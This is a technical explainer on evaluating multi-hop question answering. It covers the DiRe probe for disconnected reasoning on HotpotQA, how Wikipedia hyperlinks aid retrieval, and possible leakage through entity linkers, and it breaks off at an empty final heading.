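Questions with more facts have more splits. Each of n facts can go into either part, which gives 2^n arrangements. Two of these leave one part empty, and the rest come in pairs that differ only in which part is called F1. The number of splits is therefore

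(2^n − 2) / 2 = 2^(n−1) − 1

or three for three facts and seven for four. A model counts as disconnected if it succeeds on any of them. Suppose a model uses the first of three facts to find the second, but picks the third on its own. Any split that separates the first two facts breaks the link between them, and the model fails. Only the split that keeps them together and sets the third apart exposes the shortcut. Testing every split has a cost, since a four-fact question needs 14 extra runs and gives a model seven chances to succeed by luck.

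### From the raw score to the remainder

A model sometimes answers correctly in the probe after failing with the full text, perhaps because the missing paragraph had misled it. Such a success added nothing to its original score, so it should not be subtracted from that score. The probe therefore uses the smaller of the two scores for each question:

disconnected part = average over questions of min(score with full text, score on the probe)

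remainder = raw score − disconnected part

The four questions below are invented. The numbers in brackets are the model's confidence in each answer.

| Invented question | F1, full text | Answer without first gold paragraph | Answer without second gold paragraph | F1, merged answer | Disconnected part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | right (0.9) | wrong (0.4) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
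| 2 | 100 | right (0.5) | wrong (0.7) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | right (0.8) | wrong (0.3) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | partly right (0.6) | wrong (0.2) | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 70 | | | 62.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |

On question 4, the reference answer might be "Fort Richardson, California". The model answers "Fort Richardson" when given the full text, for an F1 of 80, and "California" in the probe, for an F1 of 50.

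The raw score of 70 splits into 37.5 points of disconnected reasoning and a remainder of 32.5. Subtracting the average probe score from the raw score would leave only 7.5, because it would deduct points for question 3, on which the model had earned none. The split also depends heavily on the confidence scores. On question 2, the model found the right answer without the first paragraph but was more confident in a wrong answer. If those two confidence scores were swapped, 25 points would move from the remainder to disconnected reasoning.

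### Results from 2020

The team ran the probe on two models trained on ordinary HotpotQA questions. One was XLNet, a 2019 language model that could read all ten paragraphs at once, and the other was their own version of HotpotQA's 2018 baseline, a much simpler recurrent network. A model might fail on the probe only because a context with a gold paragraph missing is unfamiliar, so the team also tested both models after extra training on 1% or 5% of the probe data. The results barely changed, and the team reported the average of the three versions.

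XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9. By the probe's measure, 17.5 points of this came from connecting facts and 54.4 from disconnected reasoning. The older recurrent network scored 60.2, with about as many points from connecting facts as XLNet. Almost all of XLNet's 11.7-point lead therefore came from better disconnected reasoning. When the score also required the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet led by 14 points, 3 of which came from connected reasoning.

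The probe can also measure how much disconnected reasoning a benchmark allows. For this, the team trained XLNet on the probe data, so that it could learn to exploit incomplete contexts, and scored the merged outputs without taking the question-by-question minimum. It reached an F1 of 59.8 on answers, 75.7 on supporting sentences and 91.2 on supporting paragraphs. So a model can find nearly all the gold paragraphs without seeing both paragraphs of a pair together.

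These figures describe models from 2018 and 2019. Later work used the probe mainly to compare systems. For example, *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports less disconnected reasoning for its graph-based system, SeqGraph, than for the earlier Path-FiD. *FactCG* (2025) adapted the idea to models that check claims against a document, using one set of examples with enough evidence for a verdict and another without it.

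### Checking the probe itself

As a check, Trivedi and colleagues built a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, much like single-paragraph BERT. It can't connect paragraphs, so its remainder should be about zero. It scored 67.4 on HotpotQA and almost the same on the probe, as expected.

This check is easy to pass. A model of this kind scores each paragraph independently of the others, and its highest-scoring paragraph is present in at least one of the two runs, so the merged answer will nearly always match the original one. The result confirms that the probe detects this kind of model, but not that a model which does connect facts gets a large remainder, because the team had no model known to connect facts.

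Several things could make the probe count connected reasoning as disconnected. One is a distractor paragraph that supplies the same information as the missing paragraph. For example, a question asks whether Greg Costikyan, a game designer, has the same profession as John Dolmayan. Without the paragraph on Dolmayan, a reader can still learn from a paragraph about the band System of a Down that he is its drummer. The team had crowd workers check one random distractor for each of 115 questions, and only two (1.7%) were substitutes. But HotpotQA supplies eight distractors per question, so at that rate about 13% of questions would have at least one substitute. This is only a rough guess because it is based on two cases.

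Yes or no questions are another source of error. A model that guesses when a paragraph is missing will be right about half the time, and its correct guesses count as disconnected reasoning.

### What the remainder can hide

The part of the score that disconnected reasoning doesn't explain isn't necessarily due to connected reasoning. A model may give a different answer with the full text because the extra paragraph ruled out a rival candidate, or because the text was longer. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently on a partial context and that their test covers only one form of bad reasoning.

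Removing a passage also leaves surface clues. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on features such as passage length and the number of words shared with the question. Given a complete set of MuSiQue passages and the same set with a supporting passage removed, it ranked the complete set higher about 92% of the time. A language model could become less confident because of the same clues, without having followed the chain of facts. This would lower its score on the probe and increase the remainder.

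The probe also needs a list of supporting facts for every question. Someone testing a system on company documents would have to mark these by hand, and any fact they missed would stay in the context.

The probe's most serious limit with current models is that they may have memorised the facts it removes. Suppose a model has memorised that the Cold War began in 1947. When the probe removes that fact from the text, the model can still use the year to pick out India. The model has connected a memorised fact with one in the text, but the probe counts the answer as disconnected. Trivedi's team accepted that this is unfair to the model. They proposed a transformed dataset in which models must also recognise incomplete contexts, which reduces the problem. Testing a model without documents can show which facts it has memorised.

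### Has anyone run it on current language models?

No one appears to have published a run of the full probe on a language model from 2025 or 2026. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler came closest in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), where they tested Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023. Its F1 was 68.7 on 4,174 original questions and 44.2 on 5,000 probe examples. They concluded that language models use HotpotQA's shortcuts even without training on the benchmark.

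The 24.5-point difference is not a DiRe remainder, though. Bhuiya and colleagues say their probe removes only the paragraph that leads to the answer, and the two sets differ in size, so they could not have compared scores question by question across both. The same model scored only about 51 in their baseline test on HotpotQA, which makes the 68.7 hard to interpret. They also did not separate shortcuts from memory.

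They also tried a method that needs no confidence scores. For 1,000 HotpotQA questions, they asked Llama-2-13B the full question and the two simpler questions that make it up. It got the full question right 52.1% of the time, and 10.7% of the time it did so while getting at least one of the simpler questions wrong. So it probably reached about a fifth of its correct answers without working through both simpler questions, compared with nearly half for older models trained on HotpotQA. This method can't detect when a model knows both parts but doesn't combine them.

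For current models, the deletion test by Tao and colleagues gives enough information to work out a limit. They removed the supporting sentences of each gold paragraph in turn, but did not merge the two answers. Three things can happen to a question that a model got right with the full text:

- Both answers remain right. The merged answer is then right whatever the confidence scores, so the question counts as disconnected.
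- Both answers become wrong, and the question goes into the remainder.
- Only one becomes wrong, and the confidence scores decide.

The Behavioral Necessity Rate scores these cases as 0, 1 and 0.5. The average on HotpotQA was 16.6%, so at most 33.2% of the correct answers can have failed after either deletion. With an average accuracy of 81.2%, the remainder is at most about 27 points, and at least 54 points would count as disconnected. Removing whole paragraphs, as the DiRe probe does, would probably cause more failures and raise the limit on the remainder. The 54 points are close to XLNet's 54.4, but a much larger share of them may come from memory.

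The reasoning a model writes out can show whether its argument is good, but not how it found the answer, so reading it can't replace running a probe. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had people judge 2,598 responses with written reasoning to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Of the 2,114 correct answers, only 28 came with reasoning that pursued the wrong target or did not lead to the answer given. But a model can write a good two-step argument for an answer it remembered or guessed from its type.

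### Getting the confidence scores

XLNet answered by selecting a stretch of text, and it scored every candidate on the way, so its confidence scores came at no extra cost. Current language models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model's developer gives access to the probability of each token, a natural score for an answer of k tokens is the average of their logarithms:

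s(a) = (log p1 + log p2 + … + log pk) / k

Chu and colleagues use this measure for a different purpose, to train models. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they have more tokens. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets the same score as one whose tokens both have 0.6. The score still depends on wording, since a model may split its probability between "Britain" and "the United Kingdom". It is also nearly useless if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the answer is almost certain in both runs by the time the model reaches it.

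Another option is to ask the model a yes or no question about its answer and use the probability of "yes". Han and colleagues scored passages for completeness this way and found that the scores depended on how they batched the inputs, which could reverse a close comparison between two answers. For models that don't reveal probabilities, one can ask each question perhaps 20 times and use the share of responses that agree, at 20 times the cost.

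One can also report a range, which doesn't require confidence scores. The low end counts a question as disconnected only if both runs are right, and the high end counts it if either run is right. The range may be wide for bridge questions, because one of the two runs usually lacks the paragraph with the answer.

Whichever score is used, the instructions to the model need to be the same in every run and should require an answer. XLNet always had to give one. A language model that is allowed to reply that the text is insufficient may decline whenever a paragraph is missing. The disconnected part of its score would then shrink, even if it had answered the original questions by matching answer types.

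## Check how much retrieval depends on Wikipedia's links

Single-paragraph models and the DiRe probe test how a system uses paragraphs it is given. In the full-wiki setting, a system must first find the two gold paragraphs among more than five million, and several of the strongest early systems did this by following the links between Wikipedia articles. This method suits HotpotQA unusually well because Yang and colleagues followed the same links to pick the paragraph pairs for bridge questions.

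### Five million paragraphs or five links

Akari Asai and colleagues built a system that searches along Wikipedia's links and described it in *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering*. Their hyperlink graph for HotpotQA has about 5.2 million first paragraphs and 23.4 million links, so the average paragraph has

23.4 million / 5.2 million = 4.5 outgoing links

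Suppose a system is looking for the birthday of Radiohead's singer and has found the paragraph on the band. Links from that paragraph narrow the candidates for the second gold paragraph from 5.2 million to a handful, and picking one of those at random would be right about a fifth of the time.

Gold paragraphs probably have more links than average, because Yang's program picked the target page first, so a paragraph with many links had more chances of being selected. But even 50 links would narrow the search by a factor of about 100,000. Links are also easier to follow in HotpotQA because its collection contains only the first paragraph of each article, so each link leads to a single paragraph. When Asai's team built a graph of all Wikipedia paragraphs for other benchmarks, they had to connect each link to every paragraph of the target article.

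The advantage is smaller in the other direction. A popular page can have far more incoming links than outgoing ones, so a system that finds the bridge entity first has more candidates to sort through. For comparison questions, there may be no link at all. *Differentiable Reasoning over a Virtual Knowledge Base* (Dhingra, Zaheer and colleagues, 2020) describes DrKIT, a system that matches the question to 20 article titles and then follows links in both directions. For 87% of the development questions, the gold paragraphs were within two links of those titles. However, two links in either direction can lead to a very large number of paragraphs, so the system must still select from many candidates.

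A system that follows a link from Radiohead to Thom Yorke has used one document to find the next, as the question is meant to require. Following a link is therefore not a shortcut in itself. But the guarantee that the second paragraph is one link away is an artefact of how the dataset was built, and a system that relies on it may search much less well in documents that aren't linked.

### What the links added

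In *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a simple way of using links. They added the pages linked from the paragraphs that a TF-IDF search returned, then reranked everything with BM25, another measure of word overlap. Recall at 10, here the share of questions with both gold paragraphs in the top ten, rose from 29.1% to 50.0%. A linked paragraph still had to share words with the question to rank that high, so the method could miss paragraphs connected only by a link.

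Asai's team calculated how much following links improves retrieval. The first 20 paragraphs from a TF-IDF search contained both gold paragraphs for 35.1% of questions. Adding every page that those 20 linked to raised the figure to 75.4%. With linked pages included, starting from 100 paragraphs raised it to 84.1%, and starting from 500 raised it to 89.2%. At an average of 4.5 links per paragraph, 500 paragraphs and their linked pages come to about 2,750 paragraphs, or 0.05% of the collection.

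Asai's graph retriever chooses among these candidates as follows.

1. A TF-IDF search supplies the starting paragraphs.
2. BERT reads each candidate paragraph together with the question and turns the pair into a list of numbers, w.
3. A recurrent network keeps a running summary, h, of the paragraphs chosen so far. The probability of choosing candidate i next is σ(w_i · h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and b is a constant learned in training.
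4. The chosen paragraph changes h. The new candidates are the paragraphs it links to, the best runner-up from the previous step, and a marker that means "stop". The runner-up lets the system combine two paragraphs with no link between them, as comparison questions often require.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it chooses the marker. It follows the eight most promising paths at once and scores each path by multiplying the probabilities along it.
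6. A larger BERT model reads each finished path as one text, picks the path most likely to contain the answer, and extracts the answer.

Following several paths protects the system from a bad first choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paragraph on a Radiohead album gets a probability of 0.7 and the one on the band gets 0.6. If the best link from the album gets 0.3 and the link from the band to Yorke gets 0.9, the album path scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the band path scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A system that kept only the best paragraph at each step would start from the album and miss Yorke. When Asai's team restricted their system in this way, its F1 fell from 72.4 to 68.7.

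The team compared the retriever with other ways of searching, all starting from the same 20 paragraphs.

| Search method | Both gold paragraphs found |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF, first two paragraphs | 10.0% |
| BERT re-ranks the 20 paragraphs | 29.6% |
| BERT re-ranks the 20 paragraphs and the pages they link to | 26.1% |
| BERT re-ranks pairs of linked paragraphs | 34.9% |
| Graph retriever | 72.7% |

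Links account for only part of the jump from 10.0% to 72.7%. BERT nearly tripled the TF-IDF result without them, and adding linked pages to its candidates made it slightly worse, presumably because it scored each page without the page that linked to it. Links were most useful to a system that could take the first paragraph into account when scoring the second. When the team removed the recurrent network, so that the system scored each paragraph on a path independently, F1 fell from 72.4 to 52.5.

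But the retriever could not have done this well without the links. Both gold paragraphs were among the 20 starting paragraphs for only 35.1% of questions. Following links made both reachable for 75.4%, and the retriever found both for 72.7%.

The graph retriever's advantage comes from bridge questions. With 500 starting paragraphs, it found both gold paragraphs for 73.7% of them, compared with 57.2% for Semantic Retrieval, a 2019 system that also added linked pages but did not learn to follow paths. It did worse on comparison questions, at 83.5% compared with 90.6%, partly because it sometimes stopped after one paragraph.

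Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *HopRetriever*, found the same divide between bridge and comparison questions by measuring what their system relied on. For each candidate paragraph, the system weighs the words around the link to it against the paragraph's own text. For example, one question asks where the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based, and the paragraph on the film contains the words "directed by" before the link to Adriana Trigiani. The wording around links received 89.5% of the weight on bridge questions and 4.6% on comparison questions. Without it, the share of questions for which the system found both gold paragraphs fell from 82.5% to 66.2%. Because the crowd workers borrowed wording from the paragraphs, this clue is probably stronger in HotpotQA than in questions from people who had not read them.

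### The fixed number of steps

A search system can also exploit the fact that every HotpotQA question is built from two paragraphs. Asai and colleagues designed a retriever that determines when to stop, then tested it with the number of paragraphs fixed in advance.

| Paragraphs on the path | F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 71.4 |
| 3 | 70.1 |
| 4 | 66.3 |
| The system decides | 72.4 |

Letting the retriever choose how many paragraphs to retrieve raised the score by one point over a fixed path of two. It chose two paragraphs for 6,639 of the 7,405 questions.

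In *Answering Open-Domain Questions of Varying Reasoning Steps from Text* (2020), Qi, Lee and colleagues tested their system, IRRR, on a mixture of HotpotQA and SQuAD questions. Forcing it to always take three steps lowered F1 by 2.1 points on HotpotQA but by 27.0 points on SQuAD, where one paragraph is normally enough. A system that can't tell when to stop can therefore do well on HotpotQA, and this weakness will only show up on a test that mixes questions needing different numbers of steps.

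### Whether other collections have links

Asai's team argued that there is nothing special about hyperlinks on the web, and they tested whether their system needed Wikipedia's. They replaced the links with the output of TagMe, an entity linker, which matches a mention in text to the page of the entity it refers to. They ran TagMe on the 100 starting paragraphs for each question and connected each paragraph to the articles on the entities it found. F1 fell by only 2.3 points, from 72.4 to 70.1.

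This is good evidence that the system doesn't need links made by Wikipedia's editors, but weaker evidence that it would work on other collections. TagMe's matches still pointed to Wikipedia articles, which HotpotQA's bridge entities normally have. A collection of company emails or court records may have no page about the person who connects two documents, so an entity linker would have nothing to link to. TagMe itself could also bring in information from Wikipedia's links, which requires a separate check.

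Qi and colleagues object that collections such as news and academic articles often lack data such as Wikipedia's links, which people have to work to produce and maintain. They also object to assuming that the number of steps is known, since users don't say how many documents their question needs. Their example, much the same as one on the HotpotQA website, is a question about Facebook that looks as if it needs only one document.

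Xiong and colleagues also object to using links on HotpotQA specifically, calling it a "perhaps unreasonably strong advantage" because the benchmark's construction guarantees that gold paragraphs follow the links. The guarantee applies only to bridge questions, but those are the large majority.

Asai's point about the web doesn't answer this objection. Many websites and company wikis do have links, but people don't choose their questions about those sites by following the links. Asai's system beat the best earlier F1 by 14.5 points on HotpotQA's full-wiki development set, but by only 2.9 points on SQuAD questions with all of Wikipedia to search. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, it scored 32.6 on exact match, against 33.3 for the best earlier system. Most questions in SQuAD and Natural Questions need only one paragraph, though, so links can't help much. A fair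 test would need multi-hop questions from people who hadn't used the links to write them.

### Searching without links

Xiong's team showed that a system can do better on HotpotQA without following any links. Their method, multi-hop dense retrieval, uses a neural network to turn each paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers, in advance. When a question arrives, the network turns it into a vector too. The system then scores each paragraph by the inner product of the two vectors, multiplying them position by position and adding up the results.

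In the second step, the system joins the question and a paragraph it has found into one text, turns that text into a new vector, and searches the whole collection again. If the first search returns the paragraph on Radiohead, the new text contains the name Thom Yorke, so the second search can find his paragraph among all 5.2 million. The table gives the share of questions for which each method found both gold paragraphs.

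| Method | First 2 paragraphs | First 10 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 10.3% | 29.1% | 36.8% |
| TF-IDF plus linked pages | 17.3% | 50.0% | 62.7% |
| DrKIT | 38.3% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| Multi-hop dense retrieval | 65.9% | 77.5% | 80.2% |

After a second model re-ranked its results, the dense retriever chose the right pair of paragraphs for 81.2% of questions, compared with 75.7% for Asai's graph retriever. The complete system was about ten times faster than the best published systems of similar accuracy. Qi's IRRR also works without links, building each search query from words in the question and the paragraphs it has already found. It reached an F1 of 78.0 on the test set, compared with 73.0 for the graph retriever. Part of that lead comes from IRRR's stronger language model, since replacing that model with BERT lowered IRRR's score by 4.9 points on a related set of HotpotQA questions.

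These results settle that a system does not need the hyperlink graph at test time to score well on HotpotQA. They don't settle whether such a system could find connected documents in general, because Xiong's team trained theirs on HotpotQA's own question pairs. Bridge pairs come from links, so the network could learn what kind of paragraph Wikipedia's editors tend to link to from another without ever seeing a link. The training was tied to HotpotQA in other ways too:

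- Xiong's team fixed the search at two steps.
- They assumed that the paragraph with the answer comes second. When they ignored the order in training, recall at 10 fell from 77.5% to 55.6%.
- They used linked pages as examples of wrong paragraphs. This mattered little, since recall at 10 was still 76.8% without them.

The dense retriever also did well on part of FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, with a recall of 69.1% against 35.8% for word search plus linked pages. But FEVER also draws on Wikipedia, and the team again fixed the search at two steps.

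Recall counts only the linked pair of paragraphs that the crowd worker saw, even if others would do equally well. Xiong's team read 50 bridge questions on which their re-ranked system had apparently failed and found that in half of them it had chosen a different but valid pair. A system that follows links is more likely to find the crowd worker's pair, so it may score higher than one that finds equally good evidence elsewhere.

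### How to run the test

Someone testing a system today can change the graph in three ways and then change the documents and questions themselves.

- **Remove the links.** The system should still read the same number of paragraphs, with the next ones in the ranking taking the places of the linked pages. Otherwise the result also depends on how much text it reads. Bridge and comparison questions need separate scores. If the system loses as much on comparison questions as on bridge questions, removing the links has probably broken something else.
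- **Replace the links with ones that a program computes from the text.** An entity linker can do this. *GraphER* (2026) uses a simpler rule that counts the names two passages share and divides by the number of different names in the target passage. If they share three names and the target contains twelve, the link has a weight of 0.25. A small loss means that the system can do without the editors' links. The questions still come from linked pairs, however.
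- **Shuffle the links.** A program repeatedly picks two links, say from a to b and from c to d, and swaps their targets, so that a now links to d and c to b. Every paragraph keeps its number of incoming and outgoing links, but the connections become meaningless. If the system gains as much from this graph as from the real one, it was benefiting from extra text or from popular pages.
- **Use text without links.** The questions should also come from people who did not use links or chains of entities to write them. This is the only one of the four tests that removes the construction artefact from the questions as well as from the search.

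A graph's source also affects what high accuracy shows. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) uses a graph built from the facts that a benchmark's makers had marked as evidence for the answers, with entities from the distractors added. That suits a study of how AI agents use the entities they visit, but high accuracy with such a graph would not show that a system could build a useful one from raw text.

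### Graph-based systems in 2025 and 2026

Nguy (2026), in *More Context, Same Budget*, comes closest to running the first and third tests on HotpotQA. Nguy gave two methods the same BM25 ranking and the same limit on retrieved text. One took paragraphs in ranked order, while the other used part of the limit for the top paragraphs' neighbours in a graph. On the 7,405 full-wiki development questions, following neighbours raised the share with complete evidence by 23.8 percentage points, with gains of 28.7 points on bridge questions and 4.2 on comparison questions. It helped on 1,952 questions and hurt on 192.

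Nguy doesn't say what relationship the graph's edges record, but the graph is almost certainly built from Wikipedia's links. It has 5.23 million nodes, matching the size of HotpotQA's collection, and 19.3 million edges. The difference between bridge and comparison questions is also consistent with a link graph.

The real graph beat both random neighbours and a shuffled graph that kept the number of links per paragraph. Nguy ran this comparison only on 3,562 questions for which the real graph was known to contain a usable route to the gold paragraphs, and acknowledges that this choice favours the real graph. The comparison therefore confirms that the specific links matter on those questions, but it doesn't measure how much they matter overall. Running the shuffled graph on all 7,405 questions would give a fairer estimate. The experiment also measures only retrieval, not answers.

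Most other recent systems don't use Wikipedia's hyperlinks. They belong to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search has found, and they build their own graphs by extracting entities from the text. They have in effect already replaced the links. Their researchers usually test the graph by switching off one component:

- *EHRAG* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 2.5% on HotpotQA and 3.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA without the step that spreads relevance through the graph.
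- *SmartRAG* (2026) reports a fall in F1 from 54.8 to 41.5 on a multi-hop test set without its graph. Searching only the graph also did worse than the full system, with 47.5.
- *Cross-Granularity Hypergraph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2025) compares its system on HotpotQA with a dense retriever that uses no graph.

Such tests show whether a component helps a particular system, but not whether the graph's specific connections matter. A shuffled graph would show that, but among these studies only Nguy's appears to have used one. *EAGR* (2026) shows that having connections is not enough. When the system followed every edge instead of selecting some, its average accuracy fell by 23.3 points, to below that of plain retrieval, because it used its budget on passages that shared only incidental details with the starting ones.

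Researchers have also tested a few systems on text outside Wikipedia. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built *HyperReCo*, which connects documents that mention the same entities and uses a neural network trained to find relevant ones through these connections. They compared it with NV-Embed-v2, a dense retriever that uses no graph.

| Test | NV-Embed-v2, no graph | HyperReCo |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, recall at 5 | 94.4 | 96.8 |
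| MuSiQue, recall at 5 | 69.5 | 74.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, recall at 5 | 76.5 | 97.8 |
| Novels, evidence recall | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Medical text, evidence recall | 96.5 | 95.9 |

The graph helped most on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose makers generated questions from chains of database facts, and not at all on novels and medical text. This would make sense if graphs mainly help when a benchmark's makers have joined documents through shared entities. But the dense retriever already found more than 92% of the evidence in the novels and medical text, leaving little room for improvement, and HyperReCo was not trained on either. The HotpotQA test was also much easier than a full-wiki search. BM25 scored 72.2 on it, compared with 19.1 at the same cutoff in Dhingra and colleagues' full-wiki results.

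*Structure Over Scale* (2026) tested what a graph contributes on medical text. Its system used the graph to select passages and gave a language model only those passages, and the model scored 0.668 for answer correctness. When the model received the names and connections in the graph instead of the passages, the score fell to 0.480. The graph helped by narrowing down what to read, as Wikipedia's links do for HotpotQA.

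## Check entity linkers for leakage

A system that uses an entity linker instead of Wikipedia's links may still depend on those links, because most entity linkers were trained on them to match names to pages. If a linker's training data included the link behind a test question, information about that question leaked into the system before the test, and removing the hyperlink graph doesn't prevent this.

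### How linkers learn from link text

Every link on Wikipedia can serve as a training example for an entity linker. When an editor links the words "Thom Yorke" in the Radiohead article to Yorke's own article, the link text is the mention, the rest of the sentence is the context, and the target page is the right answer.

Wu, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Zero-shot Entity Linking with Dense Entity Retrieval*, trained a linker called BLINK in this way. They took about 9 million links from a dump (a complete copy) of English Wikipedia from May 2019, which had 5.9 million entities. BLINK works in two steps:

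1. One neural network turns the mention and the words around it into a vector, and another does the same for the title and first ten sentences of each page. The inner product of the two vectors is the page's score.
2. A slower model reads the mention together with each of the best candidates, up to 100 of them, and picks one.

In training, the program compares the right page with the other pages in the same batch of examples. If their scores are s1 to sB, the quantity that training reduces is

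loss = log(exp(s1) + exp(s2) + … + exp(sB)) − s(right page)

With only two pages, the loss is 0.13 if the right page scores 5 and the wrong one scores 3, and 2.13 if the scores are swapped. Training on the Radiohead link therefore pushes the vector for that mention, in that sentence, towards the vector for Yorke's page.

Other linkers rely on an alias table, a list that matches each mention to the entities it might refer to. Xu, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *Hansel*, give the usual way to calculate how likely mention m is to refer to entity e:

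P(e | m) = links with text m that point to e / all links with text m

If editors had linked the word "Bill" 100 times and 60 of those links went to Bill Clinton, his probability would be 0.6. *ReLiK* (2024) points out that tables of these probabilities can match "Jordan" to Michael Jordan only if someone has linked that exact word to his page.

### From training link to test question

For the question about the birthday of Radiohead's singer, paragraph a, on Radiohead, links to paragraph b, on Thom Yorke. Suppose the linker's training data include this link. A system answering the question finds paragraph a and runs the linker on it. The linker then has to match the same mention, in nearly the same sentence, that it saw in training, so it has already learned the hop that the question was supposed to test.

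The linker learned which page each mention in the paragraph refers to, but not which mention the question needs, so the system still has to choose among them. A name like "Thom Yorke" is also easy to match without leakage. De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, found that BLINK was right for 97.8% of mentions identical to the page's title, 70.7% of those that partly matched it, and 49.4% of those that did not match at all. Leakage can therefore help most when the first paragraph uses a different name from the title of the second.

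A linker's experience of a test pair can take three forms, and they don't all count as leakage.

- **It trained on the exact link from a to b.** This is leakage, whatever the score is supposed to show.
- **It trained on other links to b.** It may have seen Yorke's name in articles about his solo albums, for instance. This is fair if the aim is to answer questions about Wikipedia, since anyone building such a system could use those links. It inflates the score if the aim is to show that the system can connect documents about people it has never encountered.
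- **It trained only on links to other entities.** It then has a general skill, which is what a linker is supposed to have. This is not leakage.

Results from Wu's team give a rough idea of the difference between the first and third of these situations. They trained BLINK's first step on 49,000 examples from fan encyclopaedias and tested it on encyclopaedias about other subjects. The right page was among the first 64 candidates for 93.1% of the training examples and 82.1% of the test examples. The score for BM25, which does not learn from the examples, also fell, from 76.9% to 69.1%, so the test encyclopaedias were harder. BLINK's score fell about three points more than BM25's, and that difference may come from having trained on the same examples.

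The effect of training on other links to the same entity is less clear. De Cao and colleagues tested their linker, GENRE, on mentions that were not in its training data. It linked 64.4% correctly when it had trained on the entity in another context and 63.2% when it had not. They caution that the language model inside GENRE had probably been pretrained on Wikipedia text about the "unseen" entities.

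A linker's bias towards popular entities matters more. Xu and colleagues give the example "Michael Jordan published a new paper in machine learning", where several leading linkers choose the basketball player. Their best model was right only 46.2% of the time when the correct entity was not the most popular one with its name. Yang and colleagues chose HotpotQA's target pages partly for their popularity, so a linker that favours popular pages will probably do better on HotpotQA than on questions about obscure people.

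### The alias table that left out the test paragraphs

In *Multi-step Entity-centric Information Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Godbole, Kavarthapu and colleagues (2019) did not use an off-the-shelf entity linker on HotpotQA. They called using one "unfair" because most linkers were trained on Wikipedia, so test-time leakage was possible. They instead built an alias table from Wikipedia's link text.

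Their system retrieves 25 paragraphs with BM25 and finds the names in them. For each name, it looks up every possible entity in the alias table, so "Bill" leads to both Bill Clinton and Billy Joel. A BERT model then scores each pair of a starting paragraph and a linked paragraph.

To keep test links out of the table, they ignored the 40 paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for each development and test question. The system only follows names from the first 25 of these, so no link in the paragraphs it starts from can have contributed to the table. The method also works on the private test set, because it doesn't require knowing the gold paragraphs. It removes at most 14,810 × 40 = 592,400 paragraphs, or about 11% of the collection. Links to the same entities from all other paragraphs remain.

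With this table, both gold paragraphs were in the first ten for 61.2% of questions, up from 25.9% with BM25 alone. So a system can gain a lot from entity links without training on the exact links it needs.

Godbole's team only raised leakage as a possibility. They did not run an off-the-shelf linker for comparison or rebuild their table with the 40 paragraphs included. No published study appears to have measured how much this kind of leakage adds to a HotpotQA score.

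Wikipedia's real links give a rough limit on how much leakage could help. A linker that perfectly remembered its training links could recover only links that editors made, so it should help no more than the links themselves. Asai's team reimplemented Godbole's method with the real links and found both gold paragraphs in the first two for 34.9% of questions, compared with 23.0% for Godbole's own version, which used the alias table. The gap of about 12 points suggests an upper limit on what leakage could add to this measure, but the two versions also differ in other ways, including the search that supplied their starting paragraphs.

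### Why TagMe is not independent of the links

Asai's graph retriever worked almost as well with TagMe as with Wikipedia's links, but TagMe itself uses those links at every stage (Ferragina and Scaiella, 2010, *Fast and accurate annotation of short texts with Wikipedia pages*).

1. It looks for phrases that editors have used as link text, in a dictionary of about 3 million.
2. For each phrase, it lists the pages that editors have linked it to. "Mexico" has 154 of them, including the country and the football team.
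3. It chooses among these pages by how often editors linked the phrase to each one and by how closely each is related to the other entities in the text. In "Diego Maradona won against Mexico", the footballer's presence favours the football team.
4. It discards matches that seem irrelevant.

TagMe measures how closely two pages are related by counting the pages that link to both. Delpeuch (2019), in *OpenTapioca*, writes out the standard formula on which it builds. If P and Q are the sets of pages that link to each of the two, and N is the number of pages in total, then

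relatedness = 1 − (log max(|P|, |Q|) − log |P ∩ Q|) / (log N − log min(|P|, |Q|))

The link behind a question can also leak through TagMe's relatedness score, which depends on the incoming links that two pages share. Suppose paragraph a mentions a little-known singer, whose page has three incoming links, and a famous producer, whose page has 1,000. Only the article containing paragraph a links to both. With TagMe's 2.7 million pages, their relatedness is 1 − 6.91/13.71 = 0.50. Without that article, it is zero. One article has little effect on popular pages. If two pages have 100 and 1,000 incoming links and share 50, removing one shared link changes their relatedness from 0.706 to 0.705. Since HotpotQA's target pages are mostly popular, this leak is probably small for most questions.

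Two features of TagMe limit the leak further. It drops any phrase that editors have linked only once, so a single link can't put a new phrase in the dictionary. Ferragina and Scaiella also built it from a November 2009 Wikipedia snapshot, which cannot contain the link from the 2015 Diamond Head Classic to Buddy Hield. But Asai's team used the public TagMe service, and outsiders cannot check whether it still matches the 2010 description. The team did not give the date of its data.

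*A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems* (2023) found that TagMe often links ordinary words that are not names, which would add irrelevant paragraphs to the graph. The 2.3 points of F1 that Asai's retriever lost with TagMe may therefore be a larger loss from noise, partly offset by a gain from leakage. The experiment does not show that the retriever would work without information from Wikipedia's link structure.

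### How to audit a linker

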